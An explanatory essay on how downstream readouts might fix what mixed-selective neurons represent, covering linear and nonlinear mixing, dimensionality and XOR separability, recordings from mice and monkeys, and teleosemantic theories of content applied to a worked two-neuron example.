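# Readout-relative content: how downstream consumers fix what mixed-selective neurons represent

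## A neuron that responds to several things at once

Neuroscientists often describe a neuron, or a group of neurons, as representing something in the world, such as an edge, a colour or the animal's own position. Many neurons respond to several such things at once, and each sends its signal to many other cells, which may use it differently. Readout-relative content is the proposal that what a signal represents depends on how it is used, so the same signal may represent one thing for one receiving circuit and something else for another. The idea draws on philosophical theories of representation and on recordings from animal brains. It also bears on transformers, the networks behind current language models, in which many components read from one shared stream of numbers.

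Two neurons are enough to set out the problem. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, imagine a pair whose firing rates depend on two features of the world, X and Y:

n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

X could be the direction in which a patch of dots drifts and Y the colour of the dots, each on a numerical scale. (The rates can fall below zero, so they make most sense as departures from a resting rate.)

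Neither neuron alone is enough to determine X. If n₁ is 0, for example, X and Y could be any pair that sums to zero, such as 1 and −1, or −1 and 1. The two neurons together determine both X and Y, because adding the two equations cancels Y and gives n₁ + n₂ = X, while subtracting them cancels X and gives n₁ − n₂ = Y. If X = 1 and Y = −1, then n₁ = 0 and n₂ = 1, so the sum is 1, which is X, and the difference is −1, which is Y.

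Neuroscientists picture this in an activity space, which has one axis for each neuron and shows the state of the whole population at a moment as a single point. Here the point is (0, 1). If X rises from 1 to 3 while Y stays at −1, the rates become 1 and 2, and the point moves to (1, 2). It moves along the diagonal (1, 1), which is the coding direction for X, a direction along which the population's position varies with X. The coding direction for Y is the other diagonal, (1, −1). Because the two diagonals meet at a right angle, a change in X does not change the population's position along Y's direction, and n₁ − n₂ stays at −1. The activity spaces of real recordings have hundreds of axes or more, and a coding direction usually draws on many neurons.

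A receiving cell can pick out one of these directions with a weighted sum. In the model used in *Mixed selectivity* (Tye, Miller and colleagues, 2024), the cell multiplies each incoming rate by a weight, adds up the products and fires only if the total exceeds a threshold. This operation is called a linear readout, with or without the threshold. A target cell with weights 1 and 1 computes n₁ + n₂ and so follows X. A target with weights 1 and −1, where the minus sign stands for inhibition, computes n₁ − n₂ and so follows Y. If both have a threshold of ½ and the population is at (0, 1), the adding target gets a total of 1 and fires, while the subtracting target gets −1 and does not.

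### Pure and mixed selectivity

Both neurons in the example have mixed selectivity, meaning that each responds to two or more independent variables. Tye and colleagues illustrate the kinds of selectivity with a mouse that learns from other mice what is safe to eat. The mouse first smells a context, either banana (C = 0) or strawberry (C = 1) on another mouse's breath, and later finds a stimulus, either a banana (S = 0) or a strawberry (S = 1).

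A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one of the variables. One whose rate is 1 − S fires for a banana, whatever the other mouse has eaten:

| Rate = 1 − S | C = 0 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S = 1 | 0 | 0 |

Linear mixed selectivity means that the response is a weighted sum of the variables, as n₁ and n₂ are. An example is 1 − (S + C)/2:

| Rate = 1 − (S + C)/2 | C = 0 | C = 1 |
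|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 1 | ½ |
| S = 1 | ½ | 0 |

If no weighted sum will reproduce the response, the mixed selectivity is nonlinear. The rate 1 − S × C drops only when strawberry breath and a strawberry come together:

| Rate = 1 − S × C | C = 0 | C = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| S = 0 | 1 | 1 |
| S = 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the linear table, changing the breath from banana to strawberry lowers the rate by ½ whichever fruit the mouse finds. In the nonlinear table, the same change lowers the rate by 1 if the mouse finds a strawberry but has no effect if it finds a banana. Statisticians call this dependence an interaction, and *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines nonlinear mixed selectivity in those terms. Theorists have paid nonlinear mixing a lot of attention because it lets linear readouts draw more distinctions, but the puzzle about content already arises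 with linear mixing.

To classify a real neuron, experimenters fit a regression that predicts its firing rate from variables they have chosen. One reliable coefficient means pure selectivity, and several mean linear mixing. If adding products of the variables clearly improves the prediction, the mixing is nonlinear. The result depends on the choice of variables, as Tye and colleagues point out with the example of a neuron that responds to written and spoken praise. If its firing follows the total amount of praise, it can be described either as mixing two variables or as purely selective for praise. Similarly, if we define a new variable Z as the average of X and Y, n₁ becomes a pure Z neuron, although its behaviour hasn't changed.

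Researchers disagree in this way about the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", the best-known example of cells in the human hippocampus that fire for one famous person. Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues (2022), in *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, cite it as a rare case of high selectivity for one feature. The fMRI paper treats it as nonlinear mixing, a response to a conjunction such as "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired". Vaccari and colleagues also warn that a neuron may look selective only because nobody has tested it on enough variables.

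Subject to those cautions, mixed selectivity seems to be normal in much of the cortex. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, describes a 2026 study in *Nature* in which Lorenzo Posani, Stefano Fusi and colleagues analysed recordings from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. Neurons in primary sensory areas behaved like specialists, but most neurons elsewhere were generalists, each with its own mixture of responses. The mice all did one kind of task, turning a wheel to centre an image for a reward, so some apparent specialists may have other responses that the task did not elicit. The task may also have hidden some specialisation. Fusi told The Transmitter, in *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, real-world situations.

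### Content, vehicle and error

None of this yet shows that a neuron represents anything. A representation has a content, which is what it is about or means, and a vehicle, which is the physical state that carries the content. A firing rate can be a vehicle, and so can a pattern of activity across thousands of cells. The encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) lists single neurons and population activity among the vehicles that researchers have proposed.

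Anything that has content can misrepresent. A firing rate can be wrong only if it represents something about the world, since as a physical event it is neither right nor wrong. Such errors can help explain behavior. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) describes a rat whose hippocampal cells signal its location. If the cells misrepresent where the rat is, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food. The error explains both why the rat failed and why it took that particular path.

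Correlation alone cannot determine what a neural state represents, although nearly all theories of representation require some such correspondence. Every signal correlates with many things. Choosing the strongest correlation does not help because, as Shea notes, a neural signal usually correlates best with other neural signals, namely its own immediate causes and effects. Animals also sometimes rely on weak correlations. A faint sign of a predator may be worth acting on because ignoring a real predator is so dangerous.

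It is also hard to explain error by correlation alone. Martínez imagines an internal state that either a red wall or a white wall under a hidden red lamp can cause. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "red wall, or white wall in red light", and it is correct in both cases. The same reasoning would make every apparent mistake correct, which philosophers call the disjunction problem.

The two neurons illustrate the first difficulty. If X and Y vary independently and over equal ranges, n₁ has a correlation of about 0.71 with X, the same correlation with Y, and a perfect correlation with their average. Correlation therefore cannot settle whether n₁ represents X or Y. If it settled the content at all, n₁ would represent the average, which neither target computes. Hacohen and Vishne hold that neither neuron alone tracks X or Y, which is right if tracking a variable means that its value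 can be recovered from the neuron, but n₁ does carry some information about each.

Another of Martínez's examples suggests what might determine which of these things the neuron represents. The rings in a tree stump correlate with the tree's age, and a passer-by can count them, but nothing in the tree reads them, so they represent nothing to the tree. Many philosophers conclude that a representation needs a consumer, a system that receives the signal and uses it to do something.

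### What the first neuron represents

Suppose n₁ and n₂ both project to two targets. One adds their firing rates and uses the sum to steer the eyes towards moving things. The other subtracts n₂'s rate from n₁'s and uses the difference to choose food by colour. What does n₁ represent?

"Motion" fits the first target and "colour" the second. "The average of motion and colour" fits the neuron's own response, but neither target reads out that average. Perhaps n₁ represents motion for one target and colour for the other, or perhaps it represents nothing by itself. The choice is harder than it looks because n₁ has the same weight, 1, in both readouts, so an extra unit of firing in n₁ raises both totals by one. The readouts differ only in the weight they give n₂.

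Errors raise the same question. Suppose again that X = 1 and Y = −1, so the population is at (0, 1), and a disturbance adds 1 to both rates. The adding target now gets 3 instead of 1, and the eyes move incorrectly. The subtracting target still gets the correct value, −1, because the two disturbances cancel. The population therefore misrepresents X but represents Y correctly, which Hacohen and Vishne say is possible because the coding directions are at right angles. It is much less clear whether n₁ misrepresents anything, since its rate is off by 1 but this does no harm for the subtracting target.

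The proposal that a mixed-selective neuron has a different content for each consumer combines three claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others.

The most general claim is that what a consumer does with a signal fixes the signal's content. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed theories of this kind in the 1980s. Rival theories hold that content depends on how the signal arises, so the content of n₁ could be settled before any target received it.

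Someone could accept that use matters to a signal's content without accepting that different consumers can fix different contents for the same vehicle. They could hold that the signal has one content, which has to make sense of all its uses together. For the pair at (0, 1), that content might be "X is 1 and Y is −1", with each target using only half of it.

Finally, Hacohen and Vishne assign these contents to the population rather than to the single neuron, because X and Y can be recovered only from the two rates together. On their description, the state (0, 1) carries both contents and n₁ = 0 carries neither. An experiment could therefore show that one circuit uses the sum and another the difference without settling whether n₁ represents anything on its own.

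## Nonlinear mixing and how many linear readouts a population allows

The sum and the difference are only two of the readouts that n₁ and n₂ allow. The number of different targets a population could serve depends on how its neurons mix the variables, and nonlinear mixing raises that number steeply. Two variables are enough to show why. Let a be the direction in which the dots drift, right (1) or left (−1), and b their colour, red (1) or green (−1).

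### From a square to a tetrahedron

The two variables give four conditions. The table lists the rates of four possible neurons in each, again as departures from a resting rate:

| Condition | Rate = a | Rate = b | Rate = a + b | Rate = ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right, red | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| right, green | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| left, red | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| left, green | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The first two neurons have pure selectivity, and in their activity space the four conditions are the corners of a square. A target with a threshold either fires or stays silent in each condition, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways for it to group the four. A linear readout fires for the points on one side of a straight line. If all four corners are on the same side, the target always fires or never fires, which gives two groupings. If the line cuts off one of the four corners, the target can fire for that corner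 or for the other three, which gives eight. If the line separates two opposite sides of the square, there are four more groupings, so a linear readout can produce 14 of the 16.

The two missing groupings pair diagonally opposite corners. One is "a equals b", for which the target would fire for red dots drifting right and green dots drifting left. The other is its opposite, exclusive or (XOR). Suppose that weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ did produce "a equals b". In the two conditions where the target should fire, its totals are w₁ + w₂ and −w₁ − w₂. Both must exceed θ, and they add up to zero, so θ must be below zero. In the other two conditions, the totals are w₁ − w₂ and −w₁ + w₂. These also add up to zero, and neither may exceed θ, so θ must be at least zero, which contradicts the first requirement.

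The linear mixtures n₁ and n₂ do no better. With X = a and Y = b, the four conditions fall at (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). These points form a smaller square turned by 45 degrees, and a linear readout still cannot produce the same two groupings. Adding a third neuron with rate a + b to the pair with rates a and b does not help either. The activity space then has three axes, but the four points still lie on a plane because the third rate is always the sum of the first two. A target could drop the third neuron, add its weight to each of the other two, and get the same total.

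A third neuron with the rate ab lifts two opposite corners of the square and lowers the other two, so the four points become the corners of a tetrahedron. A target that gives this neuron a weight of 1 and ignores the others, with a threshold of 0, fires exactly when a equals b. A target can now produce all 16 groupings, because it has four numbers to adjust (three weights and a threshold) and only four conditions to satisfy. The neuron from the mouse example with the rate 1 − S × C would also work, since any interaction between the variables takes the four points off the plane.

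The third neuron adds no information about the world, since a and b already determine ab, but it changes how much of the existing information a linear readout can use. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, make the same point about the retina, whose activity contains everything an animal needs to recognise an object, but in a form that only a circuit as elaborate as the visual system can extract. They use the linear readout as a conservative benchmark because a single unit can perform it.

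Some ordinary laboratory tasks require one of the two missing groupings. Miller and Fusi (2013) describe a readout neuron that must respond when picture A precedes its partner A0, or B precedes B0, but not when the partners are swapped. It cannot do this with only specialised neurons for the separate pictures as input, but it can with one extra neuron that distinguishes A0 from B0 only after A. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar task in which mice had to combine a remembered cue with what they currently saw to turn left or right towards a reward. The correct direction followed the XOR of the two, and some cells in the back of the cortex responded to a single combination of memory and sight.

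### Counting dimensions

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti define the dimensionality of a population's activity as the smallest number of coordinate axes needed to specify the positions of all the conditions. It is 2 for the square and 3 for the tetrahedron. To calculate it, they arrange the average firing rates in a matrix, with a row for each neuron and a column for each condition, and take the rank, which is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Firing rates are positive, so the points usually sit away from the origin, which can add one to the rank. The maximum for c conditions is therefore c with this offset and c − 1 without it. At the maximum, linear readouts can make all 2ᶜ possible groupings of the conditions.

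As the number of variables grows, a linear readout of pure neurons can make a rapidly shrinking share of the possible groupings of conditions. Three binary variables give eight conditions, which pure neurons place at the corners of a cube, and a linear readout can make 104 of the 256 groupings. With four variables it can make 1,882 of 65,536, and with five, 94,572 of about 4.3 billion, or roughly one in 45,000. Pure selectivity also limits dimensionality when variables have more values. Two variables with k values each give k² conditions, but Fusi and colleagues calculate that pure neurons can reach only 2k − 1 dimensions, counting the offset. For k = 10, that is 19 out of a possible 100.

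Nonlinear mixing closes the gap only if the neurons differ from one another, since ten copies of the ab neuron together add only one dimension. Random connections onto neurons with nonlinear responses produce this variety efficiently, without careful wiring. Fusi and colleagues cite evidence that the fruit fly's olfactory system may work this way.

Unlike the classification of a single neuron, dimensionality stays the same when the experimenter redefines the variables. It depends on which conditions the experimenter includes and treats as distinct. Fusi and colleagues discuss an experiment in which monkeys reached for targets in 27 places. If the neurons respond alike to every three neighbouring directions, the maximum dimensionality is about nine, not 27. A simple task can reveal only a few dimensions, no matter how many neurons are recorded.

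The number of dimensions also does not equal the number of things the population responds to. Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, warns neuroscientists against relying too heavily on any one interpretation of the measure. He compares a flat sheet of paper with the same sheet folded into an origami crane. The surface has two dimensions in both cases, but the crane occupies three. Similarly, the tetrahedron occupies three dimensions although only direction and colour vary.

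### A memory task in monkeys

The main evidence that prefrontal cortex works near the maximum comes from Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*. They analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures and the order in which they appeared. After a delay, the monkeys either judged whether a new sequence matched the first (recognition) or picked out the two pictures in the right order from a larger display (recall). Four pictures give 12 ordered pairs, and the two kinds of test make 24 conditions, which a readout could group in 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways.

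Noise makes the rank useless on data like these. A neuron's rate varies from trial to trial even in the same condition, so estimates of each condition's mean position in activity space contain chance errors. These errors push the points off any plane they share, and the rank comes out at its maximum whatever the true geometry. Rigotti and colleagues instead counted the groupings of conditions that linear decoders could separate. They trained the decoders on some trials and tested them on others, and counted a grouping only if the separation held on the new trials. The number of such groupings grows exponentially with dimensionality, so its logarithm gives an estimate of the dimensionality. The estimate reached the maximum that the task's conditions allowed.

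They also artificially removed each neuron's selectivity for one aspect of the task, so that its average response no longer distinguished the values of that aspect. A decoder could still recover the aspect from the population. The b and ab neurons in the table show how this is possible. Each has an average rate of zero when the dots drift right and also when they drift left, so an experimenter who tested the cells one at a time would conclude that direction was absent. Yet the dots drift right exactly when the two rates agree. A single linear readout of these two neurons could not report the direction, because again no line can separate the cases where the rates agree from those where they differ.

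On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality collapsed. The identity of both pictures could still be decoded with high accuracy on those trials, which suggests that the monkeys had not simply missed or forgotten one. The change was in the nonlinear part of the responses. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti conclude that the information was present but no longer in a format that downstream circuits could use to produce the right response, and they point to a similar collapse in rodents. Their reading is plausible, but the evidence is correlational. A lapse of attention could also have weakened the nonlinear responses and separately caused the wrong choice.

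### What many dimensions cost

A readout that has to generalise can do better with fewer dimensions. Suppose a readout is trained on red dots alone to report their direction, and is then tested on green ones. In the square, the red conditions are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and the line midway between them also sorts the green dots correctly. In the tetrahedron, the red conditions are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1). They differ as much on the third neuron as on the first, so a readout with its boundary midway between them weights both neurons equally and computes a + ab. For green dots b is −1, so a + ab is zero for both directions and the readout cannot tell them apart.

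Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, measure this ability by training a decoder on some conditions and testing it on others. They call the test score cross-condition generalisation performance, and call a population's representation of a variable abstract if the score is clearly higher than randomly placed points would give. They compare it with shattering dimensionality, the average accuracy of linear decoders over all the ways of splitting the conditions into two equal groups. One measure usually falls as the other rises.

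The trade-off is not strict, however. If the third neuron's response is halved, so that its rate is ½ab, the tetrahedron becomes flatter but all 16 groupings remain available. The decoder trained on red dots now gives the third neuron half the weight of the first and computes a + ¼ab. For green dots this equals ¾a, which has the right sign for both directions. But a target that reads "a equals b" receives only half the signal, so noise causes more errors.

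Bernardi and colleagues found such a compromise in monkeys that learned how to respond to each of four images in two contexts. The monkeys had to hold a button for some images and release it for others, and only some correct responses earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the context switched without warning, which changed the rules for all four images. After experiencing the switch with one image, the monkeys did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context, so they were not relearning each image separately. In the hippocampus and two areas of prefrontal cortex, the population represented several variables in an abstract format, yet linear decoders could still distinguish the two groups in a large share of the 35 ways to divide the eight image-context conditions into two equal groups.

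The effect of nonlinear mixing on noise depends on what the target requires. Fusi and colleagues consider a task of judging which ear receives the louder sound, with one neuron for each ear. A decoder trained on a few examples in both dimensions can fit their accidental variation and misplace its boundary. Subtracting one firing rate from the other first removes that risk. However, *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* gives theoretical reasons why mixed codes can make decoding more reliable in general, even if no linear readout benefits.

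Both claims hold for the four dot conditions. Suppose we can add one neuron to a and b. If it copies a, conditions that differ only in colour stay 2 units apart. If it responds to ab, every pair of conditions is √8 (about 2.8) units apart, so a target that distinguishes all four conditions makes fewer errors. A target that reads out only direction does better with the copy, which widens the gap between rightward and leftward from 2 to 2.8 units, while the ab neuron leaves it at 2.

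Learning appears to move prefrontal cortex from one arrangement towards the other. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded 376 neurons in two macaques from their first session with an XOR rule. A colour appeared, then a shape, and a reward followed a blue square or a green diamond but not a blue diamond or a green square. At first, decoders could recover colour, shape and the XOR of the two, and the neurons mixed them more or less at random. With training, colour, shape and the shape's width (which never predicted reward) became harder to decode, but the XOR did not. Average decoding accuracy over all 35 equal splits also fell. When the experimenters later introduced new stimuli, the activity came to separate rewarded from unrewarded combinations along the same axis as before.

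Wójcik and colleagues think this reconciles two views of prefrontal cortex. While an animal doesn't yet know which rule applies, random mixing allows a linear readout to implement many possible rules. When the animal keeps using a single rule, a few robust dimensions serve it better. Monkeys in different experiments may therefore show high or low dimensionality partly because they are at different stages of training.

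### Readouts that are possible and readouts that exist

The mouse study that *Nature* published in July 2026 extends this kind of count across the cortex. In the preprint, *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) fitted the activity of 13,733 neurons to eight variables: the side and contrast of the image, the mouse's choice and its outcome, wheel turning, whisking, licking, and whether images were currently more likely on the left or the right. They identified the specialists in primary sensory areas by looking for groups of neurons with similar profiles and comparing the result with artificial data that had the same averages and covariances but no groups.

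Linear separability barely depended on whether a region had such groups. Shattering dimensionality was above 90% of its maximum in every region, including the sensory areas with specialised groups. Posani and colleagues suggest that even in those areas, the neurons' responses vary enough to keep most groupings of conditions linearly separable. Another measure, based on how many directions the activity spreads along, rose from sensory to cognitive regions. The profiles are rough, since the fitted model accounted for only about 16% of the variation in firing on average. The 90% figure covers only the conditions of one fairly simple task.

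In the announcement from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Fusi said, "You can reuse these high-dimensional representations for lots of different tasks." This is a claim about capacity. When a computer finds decoder weights that separate a grouping, this shows that such weights exist, but not that any cell in the brain has them. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti explicitly assume that if a simple artificial network can read the information, the brain can too.

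This difference matters a great deal to a theory on which use fixes content. If a possible readout were enough to fix content, the monkeys' prefrontal neurons would represent nearly every one of the 16.8 million groupings of the 24 conditions, most of them arbitrary lists that no monkey has any reason to distinguish. Without a consumer, those groupings are like the rings in the tree stump. High dimensionality therefore allows many linear consumers with different contents, but it doesn't show that even two exist.

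Nonlinear mixing may serve to let several targets read one population differently, or to protect a single message from noise, so its presence alone doesn't establish its function. To find out which of the available readouts a circuit uses, experimenters have to examine the population's targets, or at least test whether the animal's choices vary with the population's activity from trial to trial.

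## Consumers and how use is said to fix content

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear the leopard call run into the trees, while the eagle call makes them look up and the snake call makes them look down. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives these calls as an example of how use could fix content. Each call represents the circumstance in which the hearers' response helps them survive. Looking up helps if an eagle is overhead, so the call that makes monkeys look up means "eagle".

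A call's meaning does not depend on what prompts it. Papineau imagines that most of the monkeys' eagle calls follow fast clouds or passing aeroplanes, and argues that the calls would still mean "eagle". Because missing an eagle can be fatal, the monkeys benefit from calling on slight evidence. They gain nothing from the false alarms, and the call persists because of the few occasions when there is an eagle. A call set off by a cloud is therefore false, however common such calls are.

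Success can also come by luck. A thirsty monkey that wrongly believes there is water in a stream may set off towards it and find a pool halfway there. Papineau answers that the belief's function is to match the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, and that it failed to do this even though the monkey drank. One successful action therefore doesn't show what a state represents.

The same analysis applies inside a single animal. Suppose a monkey's visual system produces one of three brain states, and its motor system responds by making the monkey climb, look up or look down. Here the visual system is the caller and the motor system is the consumer.

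### Content from the consumer's success

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) treats the view that consumers fix content as a form of teleosemantics, a family of theories in which content depends on biological functions. On the usual account, a thing's function is what it was selected for doing, and it keeps that function even when it can't perform it. A damaged pineal gland, for example, still has the function of secreting melatonin. This is how the theories allow for misrepresentation. Several of them say that functions can come from individual learning as well as natural selection, which matters for cortical circuits whose connections change with experience.

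In Ruth Millikan's version, a representation always stands between a producer, whose function is to make it, and one or more consumers, whose function is to respond to it in particular ways. Evolution or learning has fitted the producer and consumers to work together. The representation also belongs to a set of related ones. For the consumer to do its job in the Normal way, the members of the set must correspond to states of the world by a systematic rule, and the content of each member is the state that the rule pairs it with. "Normal", with a capital, refers to the way earlier consumers succeeded on the occasions that explain why consumers of this kind still exist, which may not be the usual way.

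The honeybee's waggle dance illustrates such a rule. The dance varies in length and direction, and the bees that follow it adjust their flights accordingly. Those flights have led to nectar when the dance corresponded to the nectar's distance and direction, so that correspondence gives each dance its content.

With n₁ and n₂, each pair of firing rates is like one dance. The circuit that steers the eyes adds the rates, and it has succeeded in the past when X, the motion, was equal to n₁ + n₂. The circuit that chooses food subtracts them, and it has succeeded when Y, the colour, was equal to n₁ − n₂. The state (0, 1) therefore means "X is 1" for the eye circuit and "Y is −1" for the food circuit. (A single rule that pairs each state with values of both variables would also explain both successes, so Millikan's definition does not by itself require two contents.)

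The rate of n₁ alone has no truth condition under either rule, since it determines neither X nor Y. But it contributes to both. If n₁ rises by 1 while n₂ stays the same, X under the eye circuit's rule and Y under the food circuit's rule each rise by 1. If n₂ rises by 1 instead, X goes up and Y goes down. Millikan describes the parts of sentences similarly. Replacing "Fred" with "Ginger" changes which individual a sentence is about, although neither name is true or false.

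Papineau's version starts from the consumer's purpose. Suppose a consumer's purpose is to achieve an end E, and it responds to a state R with behaviour B. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures B will bring about E. The end can be more specific than survival. The heart's function is to pump blood, so it has not failed if oxygen runs short because the lungs are damaged. Similarly, the eye circuit succeeds if the eyes land on the moving thing, whether or not the animal gains from looking at it. Its signals are therefore about motion rather than food or danger.

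A consumer's specific purpose can also be to produce further representations. This matters because most cortical neurons send signals to other neurons, not to muscles. In Papineau's example, an edge detector in the visual system represents edges because a later mechanism, which builds representations of whole objects, treats the detector's output in ways appropriate to edges.

### Content from causes and content from tasks

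Karen Neander holds that a state represents what it has the function of responding to. The standard test case is a frog that shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. On Millikan's theory, the signal in the frog's visual system means "frog food", because striking benefited earlier frogs only when food was there. Neander points out that nothing in the visual system responds to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured it for doing so. Selection favoured it for responding to small, dark, moving things, so on her theory that is what the signal represents.

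The system also responds to light reflected from the fly, but Neander excludes the light from the content because selection favoured the response to light only as a means of responding to the thing that reflects it. On this theory, a frog that snaps at a dark, moving pellet makes no perceptual error, but a frog with a damaged thalamus, which may try to catch the experimenter's hand, misrepresents what is in front of it.

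Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu sharpens the disagreement. These imaginary creatures are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that responds to red. The mutants enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory the state means that the place is free of predators, although a kimu might be unable to recognise a predator and would walk towards a red flag in the middle of a pack of them. On Neander's theory it means "red". Millikan accepts the odd result, and Carolyn Price has defended it by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red is.

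For n₁, Neander's approach points to a single content that does not depend on the target. The neuron responds to the average of X and Y, so if responding that way is its function, n₁ = 0 represents that X and Y sum to zero. But Neander offers the theory only for sensory and perceptual states, whereas mixed selectivity is most common outside the primary sensory areas. A second difficulty is that random wiring could produce the mixture. In that case, evolution may have favoured a varied population without favouring this neuron's particular response. n₁ might then have no such function until learning gave it one.

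Shea's theory combines correlation with use. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, representational systems have three features on this theory. First, they produce some outcome robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes barely qualifies, and one that responds only to temperature does not. Second, natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilised the outcome, though a designer's intentions can take the place of this history. Third, parts of the mechanism stand in exploitable relations to the environment, such as correlations, that help bring about the outcome.

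Shea calls an outcome that is both robust and stabilised a task function. A correlation contributes to content if it directly explains how the system performs a task function. None of these conditions requires a later stage that reads the vehicle. The animal with n₁ and n₂ has two task functions, looking at moving things and choosing food. The correlation between n₁ + n₂ and X explains the looking, and the correlation between n₁ − n₂ and Y explains the choosing. The same activity carries two contents because it serves two tasks, whether or not two circuits read it. If both circuits contributed to a single task, Shea's theory would give less reason to assign each its own content.

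The table applies each theory to the pair at (0, 1), and then to the disturbance that adds 1 to both rates and misleads only the eye circuit:

| Theory | n₁ = 0 alone | The pair at (0, 1) | After the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan, Papineau | No complete content | "X is 1" for the eye circuit, "Y is −1" for the food circuit | False for the eye circuit, true for the food circuit |
| Neander | "X and Y sum to zero" | "X is 1 and Y is −1" | n₁ and n₂ are both wrong, whichever circuit receives them |
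| Shea | No complete content | "X is 1" for the looking task, "Y is −1" for the food task | False for looking, true for choosing food |

Only Neander's theory clearly implies that n₁ itself is wrong. Confirming every number in the example by experiment would not decide between these verdicts, because the theories differ over which facts a theory of content should explain, not over the firing rates or the behaviour. Neander wants contents that suit the science of perception, in which the brain registers an object's visible features before anything deeper, while Papineau and Millikan want contents that explain why a response works.

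### What counts as a consumer in a brain

The example has two distinct targets, but a real neuron may send branches to thousands of cells in several areas. Each cell, each area, or only the whole animal could count as a consumer. If use fixes content, this choice determines how many contents the neuron's activity can have.

The philosopher Rosa Cao argued in 2012 that a receiver of meaningful signals must be competent, meaning that it can gain rewards from its environment by acting on the signals, and must have some flexibility in how it responds. A vervet that hears an alarm call seems to meet both conditions, since responding can save its life and it can respond in more than one way. A neuron that fires whenever its weighted input passes a threshold does poorly on both. Cao concludes that signalling between single neurons is weakly semantic at best, although their firing may carry plenty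 of correlational information.

The online essay *Evolving Enactivism* quotes Cao's view that neural structures could receive only "vanishingly little" content. Cao allows that brain areas may exchange some minimal kind of meaningful information, but finds the full combination of flexibility and competence only in whole organisms.

Edwards (2016), in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A neon sign can represent a drink because someone made it to stand for the drink, but it functions as a representation only when it provides input to someone in the street. Edwards finds the same ambiguity in talk about the brain, where a pattern of firing across many cells is a representation-as-origin and the pattern of signals arriving together at the dendrites of one receiving cell is a representation-as-input.

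Edwards imagines a scene that makes 73,456 of a million cells in the visual cortex fire. Perhaps 6,228 of these send branches to each cell in one part of the temporal lobe, and 18,992 send branches to cells in prefrontal cortex. No cell receives the whole pattern, so one representation-as-origin gives rise to many representations-as-input, which differ in content and function. Silent cells matter too, because a cell can detect a line only if the absence of signals from either side of the line also affects it.

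The argument for single cells is that signals have to arrive together somewhere before anything can respond to their combination. Edwards compares the alternative to giving each person in a group one word from a newspaper and expecting the group to understand the news. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people can pass their words on to each other, and neurons can pass on their signals. Edwards is mainly concerned with conscious perception, where the argument leads to the surprising conclusion that each percept belongs to an individual neuron. The distinction between origin and input is useful even without accepting that conclusion.

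On Edwards's account, if the eye and food circuits are two brain areas that both receive input from n₁, each receiving cell in either area is a consumer. The firing of n₁ also has some meaning of its own, because its branches join different signals in different places. But Edwards gives no rule for what the combined input means to a cell, and treats the link between a physical input and its meaning as a brute fact. Edwards also denies that content depends on a cell's output, since a cell has access only to its inputs. Edwards's account is a consumer theory in a different sense from Millikan's, in which the consumer's successes fix the content.

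If we combine Millikan's rule with Edwards's choice of consumer, we get many contents. Cells in the eye-steering area will not all have weights of exactly 1 and 1. One with weights of 1 and 0.9 computes n₁ + 0.9n₂, which is 0.95X + 0.05Y. Taken alone, that cell would seem to use the signal as a report of motion mixed with a little colour. Each of its neighbours would have a slightly different mixture, even if the area as a whole steered the eyes by X alone.

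Cao's conditions have the reverse effect. The two areas belong to one animal, and the animal, rather than either area, eats the food and benefits from looking in the right direction. If only the animal is a full consumer, n₁ has one consumer, and the claim that its content varies between consumers does not apply inside the brain. At most, the two areas would give its activity two contents of Cao's minimal kind.

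Papineau's specific functions offer a level between the cell and the animal. The eye-steering area can succeed at its own job while the animal goes hungry, and the food-choosing area can succeed while the eyes point the wrong way. Since each area has its own standard of success, it is reasonable to count them as two consumers. Cao could answer that the areas don't receive the rewards themselves. The disagreement is then about whether a consumer must benefit from its successes or only have a function at which it can succeed or fail. Having a function seems sufficient for explaining why the eyes missed their target, since that explanation depends on the eye-steering area's job and input, but not on any benefit to the area.

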